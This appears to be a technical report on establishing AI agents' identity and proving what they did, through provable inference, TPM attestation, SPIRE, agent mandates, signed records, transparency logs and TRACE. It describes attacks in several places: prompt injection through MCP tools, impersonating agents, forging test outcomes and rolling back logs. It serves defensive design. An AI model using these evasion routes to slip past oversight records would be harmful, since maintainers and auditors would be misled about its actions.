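Provable inference became feasible for larger models in 2026. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, built with academic partners and tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.8 MB and takes about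 17 seconds to check. The overhead per GPU is roughly 72 times that of normal inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

Solberg's system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which is 41 to 50 times as long as generating them. FlashProve's multiple has a different baseline, so the two can't be compared directly. By Solberg's own comparison, FlashProve takes 6 to 11 times less work per active parameter than Sable on a model of the same general type, one that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

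The two systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks a single token by default, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the decision to stop. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so for now it suits open models.

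Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact integers. The integer version of Sable's main test model has the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. On two general benchmarks, the integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, so the quality is similar even though the words would often differ. An auditor can't use these proofs to check a reply from the original model, so a provider who wants to use them has to serve the integer version.

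Song, an independent researcher, proposes keeping the original arithmetic unchanged and proving that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct to within rounding error. A provider who falsified half of the work would pass one check with probability 1/2 and 105 checks with probability 2^−105. Even with 2^64 attempts, the chance of success would be about 2^−41. However, at the default setting a provider can falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. The approach is also at an early stage, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

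### Hardware measurement or proof

| | Hardware measurement, as in Omega | Proof of inference, as in FlashProve or Sable |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has to trust | The chip makers, their firmware, the measured software, and the absence of physical attacks | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
| What it covers | The whole runtime, including tools and policies | The model's calculation |
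| Model | Any, in its usual number format | An integer version |
| Running cost | Less than 3% of model throughput, plus the time to start and measure | Roughly 40 to 95 times the cost of inference |
| Evidence about the machine | Yes | None |

A proof requires less trust, but still some. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that their protocol is sound. They don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, but they provide a slow reference verifier that Lean has checked. The 2026 attacks on cryptography are also a concern here.

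Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks and attacks that exploit information leaking from the processor. This is a serious limitation for an auditor who suspects the cloud operator, and a proof of inference avoids it.

The high multiple also matters less for a single important action than for a busy service. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. A maintainer could easily pay that for the call that produced the patch in version 2.4.1, even if nobody would pay it for every chatbot reply. But a coding agent may make hundreds of calls with much longer inputs before it settles on a patch, and the cost and waiting time of proving them all add up.

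A proof also can't identify the machine or the agent. Song describes the claim as one about possessing a valid computation, not about which GPU ran it, so someone could produce the proof later on another computer. If the maintainer attached one to record 2, the auditor would know that the committed model could have written the patch from that input. The auditor would still need evidence from the machines to know whether the coding agent received that patch and whether anyone ran the 212 tests on it.

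## From an attested machine to an agent's identity

The package registry that receives version 2.4.1 accepts or refuses a credential; it doesn't replay event logs or read launch measurements. Somebody therefore has to turn the evidence about the machine and its software into a credential that the registry recognises as the coding agent's. Usually the credential is issued only after a successful attestation and expires quickly, so a machine that fails its next check soon has no valid credential.

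### How SPIRE issues a certificate

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, is an open standard for naming programs and giving them short-lived certificates. SPIRE is its reference implementation. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server that signs the certificates and a helper program on each machine that hands them out. The helper is called an agent in SPIRE, but "node agent" avoids confusion with AI agents.

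If the testing server has a TPM, the testing agent can get its certificate as follows:

1. The operator registers the testing agent with the SPIRE server, giving its name, the machines it may run on, and properties its process must have, such as a particular user account.
2. The node agent on the testing server creates an attestation key in the TPM and sends the public half to the SPIRE server with the TPM's endorsement certificate.
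3. The SPIRE server checks that a recognised manufacturer signed this certificate, or that the endorsement key is on the owner's list. It then uses credential activation to test whether both keys are in the same TPM.
4. If they are, the node agent gets its own identity, with a name that contains a hash of the TPM's key.
5. The node agent fetches the registrations for its machine, creates a key pair for each one and gets the SPIRE server to sign the certificates.
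6. The testing agent's runtime requests its identity. The node agent looks up the process in the operating system, compares its properties with the registrations, and hands over the matching certificate and private key.

The TPM steps come from *SPIRE TPM Plugin* (2022), an open-source add-on. According to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, the certificates last an hour by default.

The hardware proof ends at step 4. In step 6, the node agent relies on the kernel or other software on the same machine, not the TPM, to identify the process. *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)* (Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes the process's properties as "locally-trusted".

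The plugin's procedure establishes that the chip is genuine but doesn't check any PCR, so a server with an altered kernel would pass. SPIRE's built-in TPM method, listed in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, relies on a device identity certificate. *TPM Device Identity*, from the workload identity vendor SPIRL, distinguishes a permanent identity that the manufacturer installs from a local one that the owner issues and can replace. Both kinds of identity identify the chip and don't show what software the server started.

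Operators can also use SPIRE without a TPM. The node agent might instead present a document from the cloud provider or a one-time code. An ordinary SPIFFE certificate contains a name and a public key, so an auditor would need the SPIRE server's records to find out which method the node agent used.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated that an intruder with full privileges on the machine could mislead the node agent about which process was requesting an identity and receive another program's credentials. Unit 42 hasn't seen this in a real attack, but recommends assuming that such an intruder can get every identity available on that machine.

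In the package example, an intruder on the testing server could therefore impersonate the testing agent and any other agent registered there. The coding agent's identity would be safe, because SPIRE sends each machine only its own registrations. Stolen certificates would expire within an hour, but the intruder could keep collecting new ones until the owner ended the intrusion.

The SPIRE server is a bigger target because it can sign a certificate for any name. Cappos and colleagues point out that an attacker could also tamper with a program's list of trusted root certificates and then invent identities that the program would accept.

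An operator can narrow the gap by having a verifier check the server's PCRs before step 4. A design such as Omega goes further because it doesn't rely solely on the agents' own kernel to identify each process.

### Device, measurement, instance or authority

It is still unclear what the name on the certificate should refer to. Otsuka and colleagues give four meanings of "agent", and the things they refer to have different lifetimes. A model lasts until someone retrains it, a configured agent for a session or a task, a process until it exits, and a delegated authority until the grant ends. Hardware schemes add a fifth candidate, the device. Four ordinary events show how the main candidates differ.

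| Identity refers to | Someone copies the agent | The agent moves to a new server | The operator updates the model | Two agents share a host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A device | The copy can't use the original's key | The identity stays behind, unless the owner enrols the new device | No change | Both have the same identity |
| A measurement of code and model | The copy has the same identity | No change | The identity changes | Identical agents have the same identity |
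| A running instance | The copy needs its own credential | The new process needs a new credential | A restart brings a new credential | Each has its own identity, if each has its own key |
| A delegated authority | The copy can use a plain token, but not one tied to a hardware key | A grant tied to the old key has to be replaced | No change, unless the grant specifies the model | Each has its own identity, if each has its own grant |

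A device identity that survives a model update can be a drawback, because a registry may keep trusting the coding agent for releases that a different model wrote. An identity based on a measurement changes with every small update, so the registry no longer recognizes the agent. The thousand copies running at once also share the same measurement, so the registry can't tell which one published release 2.4.1.

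Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity, the kind SPIFFE provides, distinguishes thousands of simultaneous instances of one configuration. In SPIRE, whether it does depends on how the workloads are registered. In Unit 42's example, any program that runs under a certain Kubernetes service account gets the same name. Two such programs on one machine would also receive the same private key, because the node agent makes one key pair per registration. The name then refers to a role, and the auditor can't tell which instance signed. To get separate identities, an operator has to register something unique to each instance.

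None of the four is enough for record 4. The auditor needs a key that belongs to one running instance, with a certificate that ties it to the machine, the measurements of the runtime and model, and the maintainer's grant. *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a set of slides by Trzupek from the certificate company DigiCert, proposes something close to this, an "agent passport" that accompanies the SPIFFE certificate. It lists the agent's owner, permitted actions, model and chain of delegation, and includes a receipt for the machine's attestation.

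In the slides, a log from DigiCert's demonstration records an attested certificate valid for 90 days, much longer than SPIRE's one hour. Over that period, relying parties would depend on DigiCert to repeat the attestation and revoke the certificate if it failed. Trzupek acknowledges that the industry has no standard format for the reference values of model weights and adapters.

### Agent Authenticator

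Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, is a more detailed design for joining a hardware key to a human's permission. It adapts passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites. A passkey works for only one site, and the browser determines which site that is, so a fake site can't obtain a signature for the real one. In Ganesan's design, the agent's runtime takes over the browser's role and reads the service's address from the live connection, so a model hijacked by injected text can't change it.

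The keys are in secure hardware, under the control of a background program called the authenticator, which runs separately from the agent. For the package example, the process would be:

1. The authenticator creates a key pair that works only with the package registry, and attests it with a nonce from the registry.
2. The maintainer reads a plain-language version of a mandate, which sets out what the agent may do, and signs the mandate with their own passkey. The registry checks the attestation and the mandate, then links the agent's public key to the maintainer's account.
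3. When the agent tries to publish, the authenticator checks that the mandate allows this and hasn't expired.
4. The mandate requires fresh approval for publishing, so the authenticator sends a summary to the maintainer's phone. The maintainer's signature covers the hash of this one request.
5. The authenticator signs the request, which contains the registry's challenge, the action, the mandate's hash and a counter.
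6. The registry checks all of this and issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

If the counter fails to increase, the registry revokes the key, because this is a sign that someone has cloned it. The maintainer can also revoke this agent's key without affecting their own login or any other agent. When work moves from a laptop to the cloud, the new agent gets its own key and a narrower mandate, and the old key stays on the laptop.

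Services don't have to interpret every manufacturer's evidence. A verifier reduces it to one of four assurance levels:

| Level | Where the key is | What the level leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In software | Anyone who can read the key can copy it |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store, or replaced by a cloud workload identity | The operating system or the cloud service |
| AL2 | In dedicated hardware, such as a TPM | Intruders on the machine can still try to use the key |
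| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime | Flaws in the TEE or in the measured code |

For example, a registry could require AL2 and human approval for every release. If a service supports only old-style tokens, the authenticator would fetch one through a broker, hide it from the model and rate the action no higher than AL1.

Most developers' machines would reach AL2, where the hardware can't identify the program that requests a signature. The authenticator accepts requests only from processes it started itself, and Ganesan concedes that an administrator can defeat this check. The threat model excludes intruders with administrator or kernel privileges on a developer's machine, so at AL2 the design doesn't solve the signing-oracle problem when such an intruder is present.

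Human approval should still limit what such an intruder can do, because the maintainer's passkey can be on another device. But if the phone's summary is just text from the authenticator, an intruder who controls the authenticator could describe a harmless release and supply the hash of a different one. To prevent this, the phone would have to compute the hash from the details it displays. Even then, a maintainer who approves "publish version 2.4.1" may not have looked for a back door in the code.

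#### Mandates and delegation

A mandate identifies the agent's key and the minimum assurance level, and lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. It also states whether the agent may delegate. If it may, the second agent's mandate has to satisfy four conditions:

child services ⊆ parent services

child actions ⊆ parent actions

child expiry ≤ parent expiry

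child minimum level ≥ parent minimum level

Suppose the coding agent may read the source code, run tests and publish until midnight, with a minimum of AL2. It could let the testing agent read the code and run tests until 6 p.m. at AL3, but not delete the repository or work until the next morning. The testing agent's key also needs its own attestation, so the coding agent can't pass its authority to an unknown software key.

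These conditions restrict the kinds of action agents may take, but not necessarily the total number. If the coding agent may publish one release and gives the same permission to two other agents, every mandate satisfies the conditions, yet the three agents could publish three releases. To enforce the limit of one release, the registry would have to count releases across all three mandates.

#### An unbuilt design

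Nobody has built the full system, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how people use it. Ganesan judges from incident reports, not from a test, that it would have blocked three of five real incidents, including the Nx theft, and contained the other two. The security analysis is informal, but Ganesan plans to model the protocol in Tamarin, the tool Omega's developers used.

The design could also fail if maintainers stop reading approval requests because they get too many, a risk Ganesan says needs user studies. Services and identity providers would also have to accept the new signatures, although the design tries to make this easier by working with existing systems such as OAuth, SSH and MCP.

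### The agent identity registry

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a permanent public identity for each agent, tied to a device. The system copies the organisation of internet domain names, with a governing body to set the rules, registry operators to keep the databases, and competing registrars to enrol agents.

To enrol an agent with a TPM, a registrar checks the endorsement certificate and runs credential activation. The registry operator then stores a hash of the endorsement key, so the same chip can't support a second identity in the same namespace (a section of the registry). This defends against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, because each hardware-backed identity in a namespace requires a separate device.

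The draft bases this on the claim that a hardware key "cannot be extracted, cloned, or transferred". As a general statement, that is too strong:

- *Extraction.* The faulTPM attack extracted secrets from AMD firmware TPMs, a type that Drake puts in the highest of five trust tiers. Later in the draft, Drake places physical extraction outside its scope.
- *Cloning.* A manufacturer that generates keys outside the chip could keep copies. The draft's abstract also includes virtual TPMs in the claim, but its table of tiers admits that they don't resist Sybil attacks by whoever operates the hypervisor.
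- *Transfer.* The draft accepts USB security keys, which one person can hand to another. For TPMs, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance* (2026) lists redirection among the attacks it addresses.

On a vulnerable TPM, an administrator could exploit the credential activation flaw that became public in August 2026 to enrol a software key as if it were in the chip. The registry would still record the real chip's endorsement key, so the attacker would get only one identity per chip in that namespace, but could use that identity on any number of machines.

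Drake also puts malware that uses the key on the machine that holds it out of scope, saying the system "provides identity, not host integrity". The draft lets a busy agent sign requests with a temporary software key that the hardware key certifies for up to an hour. A thief who copied this key and a current access token could use both elsewhere until one expired. To limit the damage, the draft recommends that tokens last five minutes or less. It also requires services to check that whoever presents a token has the matching key.

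The limit of one identity per device is also weaker than it sounds. A device can join several namespaces, and anyone with an internet domain can run a namespace. Drake concedes that a dishonest operator could issue many identities for one device within its own namespace. Services normally can't see the hardware fingerprints, so they couldn't detect the duplicates themselves.

On a shared cloud server, the limit could also be too strict. If 300 customers' agents run on one server, its TPM can support an identity for only one of them in a given namespace. The link is permanent, so a TPM that supported a previous tenant's agent could never support the maintainer's. The scheme makes more sense for robots and other machines that each run one agent.

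An owner can move an identity to a second device by enrolling it while the first still works, but if the only device breaks, the identity is lost. A model update doesn't affect the identity, because Drake deliberately identifies the hardware and leaves verifying the software to measured boot and attestation.

Drake and Ganesan also rank hardware differently. A TPM is in Drake's top tier but reaches only AL2 in Ganesan's system, while Intel's SGX, a TEE, is in Drake's third tier. Drake ranks hardware by how hard it makes obtaining many identities, and Ganesan by how hard it makes misusing one. A registry deciding whether to accept version 2.4.1 should care more about misuse.

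### Standards in late 2026

No finished standard covers all of this. Ganesan's references and Otsuka and colleagues' April survey give the following picture of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Status | What it ties an agent's identity to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Draft of an IETF working group | A workload identity such as SPIFFE's, combined with OAuth |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Draft of an IETF working group | A user's login with a company's identity provider |
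| AAuth | Individual IETF draft | The agent's own signing key, with optional attestation |
| Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) | Individual IETF draft | TPM-backed evidence of the model and policy |
| Condition-bounded credentials | Individual IETF draft | A TPM key that works only while a verified user is present |
| Agent identity registry | Individual IETF draft | A device |
| NIST project on software and AI agent identity | Concept paper and summary of comments | Not yet decided |

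AIMS has made the clearest progress. In April, Otsuka and colleagues described it as an individual submission with unfinished security sections, and in November, Ganesan cited it under the name of a working group draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, not that it has approved the design. AIMS treats agents as workloads and, according to Ganesan, doesn't tie their keys to devices or to a human's passkey.

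Drake's proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF. Drake sought standards-track status in the April version but only experimental status in the May version, which was due to expire on 24 November. The shared namespace isn't operating. All the implementations listed in the draft belong to Drake's company, and one of them, a registrar, had just over 20 test identities.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began its project in 2026. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) take this as a sign that authoritative US standards are coming. They may be right, but a concept paper doesn't specify which credentials a package registry should accept.

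### The chance of passing off a false key

All these schemes must stop an attacker from presenting a software key as one that a chip generated and protects. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (Diikun, 2026) proves a limit on the attacker's chance of success. The paper is about two phones that sign a document together, but the argument also applies to other hardware attestation.

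The party that wants proof chooses a fresh challenge *c*. If *pk* is the device's public key and H a hash function, the device computes H(*c*, H(*pk*)), and the attestation covers the result. Then, for any attacker with realistic computing power:

P(false key accepted) ≤ P(attestation broken) + P(hash collision found)

The proof bounds the attacker's chance of winning by adding the probabilities of three cases. In the first, the verifier accepts a key that no genuine chip generated, so the attacker has broken the attestation. In the second, the attacker reuses a genuine attestation for a different key or challenge, which requires a hash collision between the two key-challenge pairs. In the third, the accepted value matches no genuine attestation, so the attacker has again broken the attestation.

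An attacker who computes 2^80 SHA-256 hashes has a chance of about 2^−97 of finding a collision, so the collision term adds almost nothing to the bound. If a weak chip gives the attacker a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the attestation, the bound is also about one in a thousand, however strong the hash is.

The proof assumes that the manufacturer's root key is authentic and safe, that the chip doesn't leak keys, and that each challenge is fresh and works only once. The device must also use production attestation, not a developer mode. The proof doesn't estimate the chance of breaking the attestation. For a TPM with the August 2026 flaw and an attacker with administrator privileges, that chance could be close to 1, and the bound would then guarantee nothing.

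"False" also has a narrow meaning here, because a key counts as genuine if it came from a genuine chip, even if malware now controls the device and can request signatures. Diikun leaves such malware out of scope and states that the attestation identifies a device, not a person. It doesn't identify an agent either, so the bound covers only the hardware part of the coding agent's credential.

### Linkable hardware identities

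A permanent hardware key also lets services track its owner. If the maintainer's coding agent uses the same TPM-backed identity with a code host, a bank and a medical website, the three can compare records and discover that they serve the same machine.

Drake accepts this deliberately. The draft argues that people need pseudonyms for reasons such as dignity and free speech, which don't apply to machines, and that permanent identities make agents accountable. But an agent often acts for one person, so a record of everything the maintainer's agent does may also reveal what the maintainer reads, buys and asks about.

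Ganesan's design gives each service a different key, which removes the most obvious link, but the attestation evidence can still identify the chip. The design partly addresses this by sending services only the assurance level.

Selective disclosure is one way for an agent to reveal less about itself. A registrar hashes each fact about the agent together with a random value, then signs the list of hashes. The agent can then show a service one fact with its random value, and the service checks that their hash is on the signed list. Drake suggests that an agent could prove its trust tier this way without revealing its permanent identifier.

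This hides facts but doesn't necessarily prevent tracking. If the agent shows the same signed list to two services, they can match the hashes or the signature. They can also match the hardware key if the agent uses it with both. To prevent this, the agent would need a fresh credential and a different key for each service.

Direct anonymous attestation, which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published in 2004, deals with this problem more directly. An issuer checks the chip once and gives it a credential for a secret number *f* that the chip holds. The chip can then give any service a zero-knowledge proof that it has such a credential, without revealing the credential or *f*. Even the issuer can't tell whether two proofs came from the same chip.

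To recognise returning machines, a service can request a pseudonym. The service turns its name into a number *b*, and the chip uses its secret number *f* to compute *b^f* and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime. With *f* = 6 and a prime of 23, a service with *b* = 2 always gets 18, while one with *b* = 3 always gets 16. With numbers of realistic size, the two services can't tell that the same chip produced both pseudonyms.

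Ganesan leaves direct anonymous attestation to future work, and adding it to a provenance chain isn't simple. A service can ban a misbehaving pseudonym but can't tell other services which machine to ban. An auditor investigating version 2.4.1 also needs the machine's identity, which the method hides.

One compromise is to give different parties different information. The package registry may only need proof that the coding agent's key is in approved hardware. The action record could also contain a single hash of the chip's certificate combined with a long random value, signed along with the rest of the record. The maintainer would keep the certificate and the random value, and show them only to an auditor.

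## Signed records of what the agent did

A key can pass every check and later sign a false record. Each action record therefore needs both a signature from a certified key and evidence about the machine produced at the time of the action.

### Tying a result to a quote

A TPM quote has a field for data that the requester chooses, and this field normally contains just a nonce. Sokolov adds a hash of the action's outcome. If *o* is the outcome, *n* the nonce, *k* the attestation key and H a hash function, the quote is, in simplified form:

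*Q* = Sign(*k*, PCR values, H(H(*o*), *n*))

For record 3, in which the testing agent reports on the patched code, this could work as follows:

1. The testing agent's runtime finishes the tests and writes down the outcome, which consists of the hash of the patched code, the hash of the test report and the result, 212 of 212 passed.
2. The runtime gets a nonce from an outside verifier, which notes the time.
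3. The runtime hashes the outcome with the nonce and gives the result to the TPM, which signs it together with the PCR values.
4. The verifier checks the quote and signs its verdict.
5. The runtime stores the quote, the nonce, the event log and the verdict with record 3. Record 4 then includes a hash of the whole bundle.

Six weeks later, the auditor recomputes the hash from the stored outcome and nonce. If someone has since changed the outcome from fail to pass, the hash no longer matches the quote. No one can attach the quote to a different record either.

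Intel's SGX reports already have a field for the same purpose, so Sokolov doesn't present this as a new mechanism. Sokolov adds a link between the machine's evidence and a record of who authorised the action.

The method protects an outcome only after the TPM has signed it. A TPM accepts any value in the chosen field, so an intruder who took over the testing server after start-up could fabricate a test report, request a nonce and get a valid quote for the fake report. To do the same in a trusted execution environment, the intruder would have to subvert the measured software.

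### Sokolov's experiment

Sokolov's experiment with a software TPM on one workstation also tested this method. A simulated start-up extended PCRs 0 to 3, with PCR 3 representing the model. The experiment had no actual model, so it used a labelled digest in place of the hash of the weights, and the action record was also synthetic. A small verifier program checked the signature, the nonce and outcome, and whether the PCRs matched a recorded good state.

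| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good state, fresh nonce | Attested | The signature is valid and the PCRs match |
| A different digest in PCR 3, representing a swapped model | Contested | The signature is valid but the PCRs don't match |
| The quote from the first test, sent in reply to a new nonce | Expired | The quote contains the old nonce |
| A forged outcome, presented with the quote from the first test | Rejected without a verdict | The hash in the quote doesn't match the outcome |

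These verdicts describe the machine. Sokolov pairs them with three verdicts about permission (authorised, unauthorised and indeterminate), which come from the action record and the policy alone. This gives nine combinations, of which the experiment covered three, because its synthetic action was always authorised. Sokolov considers "authorised, contested" the most interesting failure. In the package example, that would be a properly approved patch request sent to a GPU server that had the wrong weights.

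However, none of Sokolov's three machine verdicts covers the case where the verifier reaches no conclusion about a machine. The IETF's draft scale for attestation results includes that case as one of its four tiers.

Sokolov used a software TPM, skipped certificate checks, and tested only one way of reaching each verdict. The "expired" verdict, for example, was tested with a replayed quote but not with a lapsed certificate. The forgery test also used an old quote and didn't include the harder case, in which an intruder requests a new quote for a false outcome.

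A real server would also need a different register for the model, since PC firmware already uses PCR 3 for add-in card settings. Sokolov points to the Linux kernel's file measurements, which go into PCR 10, as a way to measure a real model.

### Outputs that nobody can reproduce

The quote ties the patch in record 2 to a machine state, regardless of whether the model always picked its most likely token or sampled tokens at random. But it doesn't show that this model produces that patch from this input, and the auditor usually can't check this by rerunning the model.

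Recording the random seed may not be enough to reproduce a reply if several requests share a generator. Suppose a toy generator starts from a seed of 7 and produces each number by multiplying the last one by 5, adding 3 and taking the remainder after dividing by 16. Its first four numbers are 6, 1, 8 and 11. If another customer's request used the first two, the coding agent's request got 8 and 11, but an auditor who restarts from the seed gets 6 and 1. Sokolov therefore proposes measuring the generator's state at the start of each reply, along with the sampling settings. Even then, differences in how a GPU rounds its sums could change the reply.

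The weaker property may be enough for an investigation into version 2.4.1, because the auditor mostly wants to know which machine returned which patch, and can find the back door by reading the patch.

### Deleted and restored logs

A hash chain doesn't reveal missing entries at the end, so a cloud operator can shorten a log by restoring an older copy of the disk. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the older log still decrypts correctly.

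Omega, the agent platform that Bodea and colleagues built on confidential VMs, addresses this with a storage system called AgentStore. The platform numbers each entry using a trusted monotonic counter, which can only go up, and encrypts the entry so that any change is detectable. For example, the counter might be at 44 after the coding agent publishes version 2.4.1, and the operator might then restore a disk whose last entry is number 41. When the platform next reads the log, it can detect that the last three entries are missing.

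AgentStore also holds the agents' long-term memory, so a rollback could both hide evidence and cause an agent to repeat an action. For example, a coding agent that lost its memory of publishing version 2.4.1 might publish again.

The counter has to be somewhere the operator can't reset it, which rules out the VM's own disk. Bodea and colleagues rely on earlier designs for this. A counter can't restore the missing entries, and an auditor who wasn't there has to trust the platform's report of the counter's value.

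Omega keeps a separate log of each application's actions, including when agents start and stop, their calls to models and tools, and every policy decision. It returns the relevant part of this log with each result, so the user has a copy outside the operator's reach. Omega writes entries in batches to save time, so an operator who cut the power at the right moment could presumably destroy the latest batch before it reached the disk or the user.

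#### Registration with an outsider

An outside register gives auditors a copy that doesn't depend on the platform. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design for one, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The IETF published it in June as a Proposed Standard, so it is further along than most of the agent proposals. Its list of threats to software includes falsified test results, the same problem as in record 3.

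To register record 4, the coding agent's runtime signs it and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the record against its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. The contents can be encrypted, because the service doesn't need to read them.

A receipt can be short even if the log is huge. In a common design, the service combines the records' hashes in pairs up to a single root, much as fs-verity does with the blocks of a file. With four records, the calculation is:

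*h₁₂* = H(*h₁*, *h₂*)

*h₃₄* = H(*h₃*, *h₄*)

root = H(*h₁₂*, *h₃₄*)

A receipt proving that record 4 is in the log needs only *h₃*, *h₁₂* and the service's signature on the root. The auditor hashes record 4, combines the result with *h₃* and then with *h₁₂*, and compares the final hash with the root. For a log of about a million records, the receipt needs 20 hashes. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

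A dated receipt also helps establish when the agent acted. The TPM must have signed the quote after the verifier issued the nonce and before the service registered the record. If the nonce dates from 14:00:00 and the receipt from 14:00:09, the TPM signed within those nine seconds, provided that both clocks are right and both services are honest.

A dishonest service could show different logs to different people, which the standard calls equivocation. Auditors can catch this by comparing what they have received. They can't detect a record that nobody submitted unless the records are numbered and one number is missing, so counters and registration work best together. Registration also doesn't make a statement true. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers" but holds them accountable.

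### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to put most of this evidence into one standard record. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it had accepted the specification from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

A TRACE record is a signed token in the IETF's EAT format and reuses other standards, including SPIFFE for names and SCITT for registration. The project's Python Package Index page, TRACE (2026), gives a version 0.1 example for an agent that processes payments.

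| Field | Contents | What an auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and key | The agent's SPIFFE name and its public key | Whether several running agents share the name |
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | Who measured the weights, and when |
| Runtime | Type of hardware, measurement and a link for checking it | Whether the measured software has known bugs |
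| Policy | Hash and version of the rules, and whether the system enforced them | Whether the rules were strict enough |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | Whether the label was right |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the tool calls, and how many there were | What the calls did, which requires the transcript |
| Build provenance | The build system, a hash and a rating of the build's protection against tampering | Whether the source code was safe |
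| Appraisal | The verifier's verdict, with links to the verifier and its policy | Whether the verifier is independent |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public register | Whether the entry matches the record |

No hardware can confirm that somebody labelled the data correctly, so the project page is too generous in describing each field as independently verifiable. The model field has a similar problem. The example gives a weights hash for one of Anthropic's closed models, but a company that rents such a model doesn't have the weights and would have to rely on the provider for the hash.

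The example has a time of issue but no nonce, and no separate field for a human's grant or for a hash of the final output. An auditor investigating version 2.4.1 would need to get all three elsewhere. The example also contains a date error, as its time of issue converts to 23 June 2025 while the link to its register entry is dated 23 June 2026.

Version 0.1 supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's H100 and OPAQUE's own platform, but doesn't list ordinary TPMs. The project called it a developer preview in June and warned of breaking changes before version 1.0. The reference implementation is a runtime that enforces policy when an agent calls a tool through MCP.

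It is also unclear who will run the technical work. In June the project planned to submit TRACE to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The August announcement originally named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition, according to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026).

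The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly, so there are probably far fewer users. The endorsements in the announcement come from organisations that helped develop TRACE, and neither the announcement nor Infosecurity Magazine's article cites an outside security review. TRACE has strong backers and sensibly combines existing standards, but confidence in its security still depends largely on its developers' claims.

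Two IETF drafts have narrower aims. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, defines a receipt for a single model call, which would suit record 2. The receipt ties the model's identity and the hashes of the input and output to the platform's attestation. Tsyrulnikov stresses that the receipt is only evidence and a verifier must still judge the attestation it refers to. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a format for a whole session, including messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning. They designed it so that an agent's operator can register the records with a SCITT service.

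### Chains across several agents

In the package example, the coding agent depends on a GPU server, a testing agent and any tools that either agent calls. Each time one of them passes work to another, the sender has to check that:

- the receiving machine's evidence is recent and covers the expected software;
- the connection ends inside that machine;
- the key that signs the reply belongs to the agent that did the work;
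- the permission it passes on is no broader than its own;
- the reply includes a hash of the exact input it sent.

The last check is easy to forget. Without it, the testing agent could send back a genuine report on an older version of the code, and every signature would still be valid.

One unattested tool can weaken every record that depends on it. Suppose the testing agent runs on approved hardware but sends the code to an outside test service that offers no attestation. The service replies that all 212 tests passed. The testing agent signs record 3 correctly, but the record proves only that the agent received this reply. Record 4 has the same weakness, because the coding agent relied on the reply when it decided to publish.

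MCP makes such gaps likely. Forough and colleagues describe an analysis that found three weaknesses in its specification. A tool server can claim any permissions. It can also insert messages that appear to the model to come from the user. And when an agent uses several servers, their outputs enter the same context without reliable labels of origin. Across 847 attack scenarios, prompt injection succeeded 23% to 41% more often with MCP than with equivalent non-MCP connections. A proposed extension, AttestMCP, adds proof of a server's permissions and authenticates its messages.

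Omega's design also includes attestation for tools and MCP servers. This can reveal a substituted tool, but a tool that was malicious when somebody approved it will still pass.

Compound attestation is evidence that covers a whole chain of agents. Forough and colleagues list it among six open problems and find no established framework that combines the existing pieces from end to end.

One question is who should judge the evidence. The coding agent could forward everything to the maintainer, who would need reference values for software and hardware from many companies. Or each agent could check the next one and pass on only a verdict. The second approach keeps the evidence small, but the maintainer has to trust every agent's choice of verifier and policy, including those of agents the maintainer has never heard of.

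Another problem is that the checks happen at different times. The coding agent might check the testing server at 14:00, and the testing agent might check a tool at 14:10. Even if both checks are sound, there may be no single moment when anyone knew the whole chain was in a good state.

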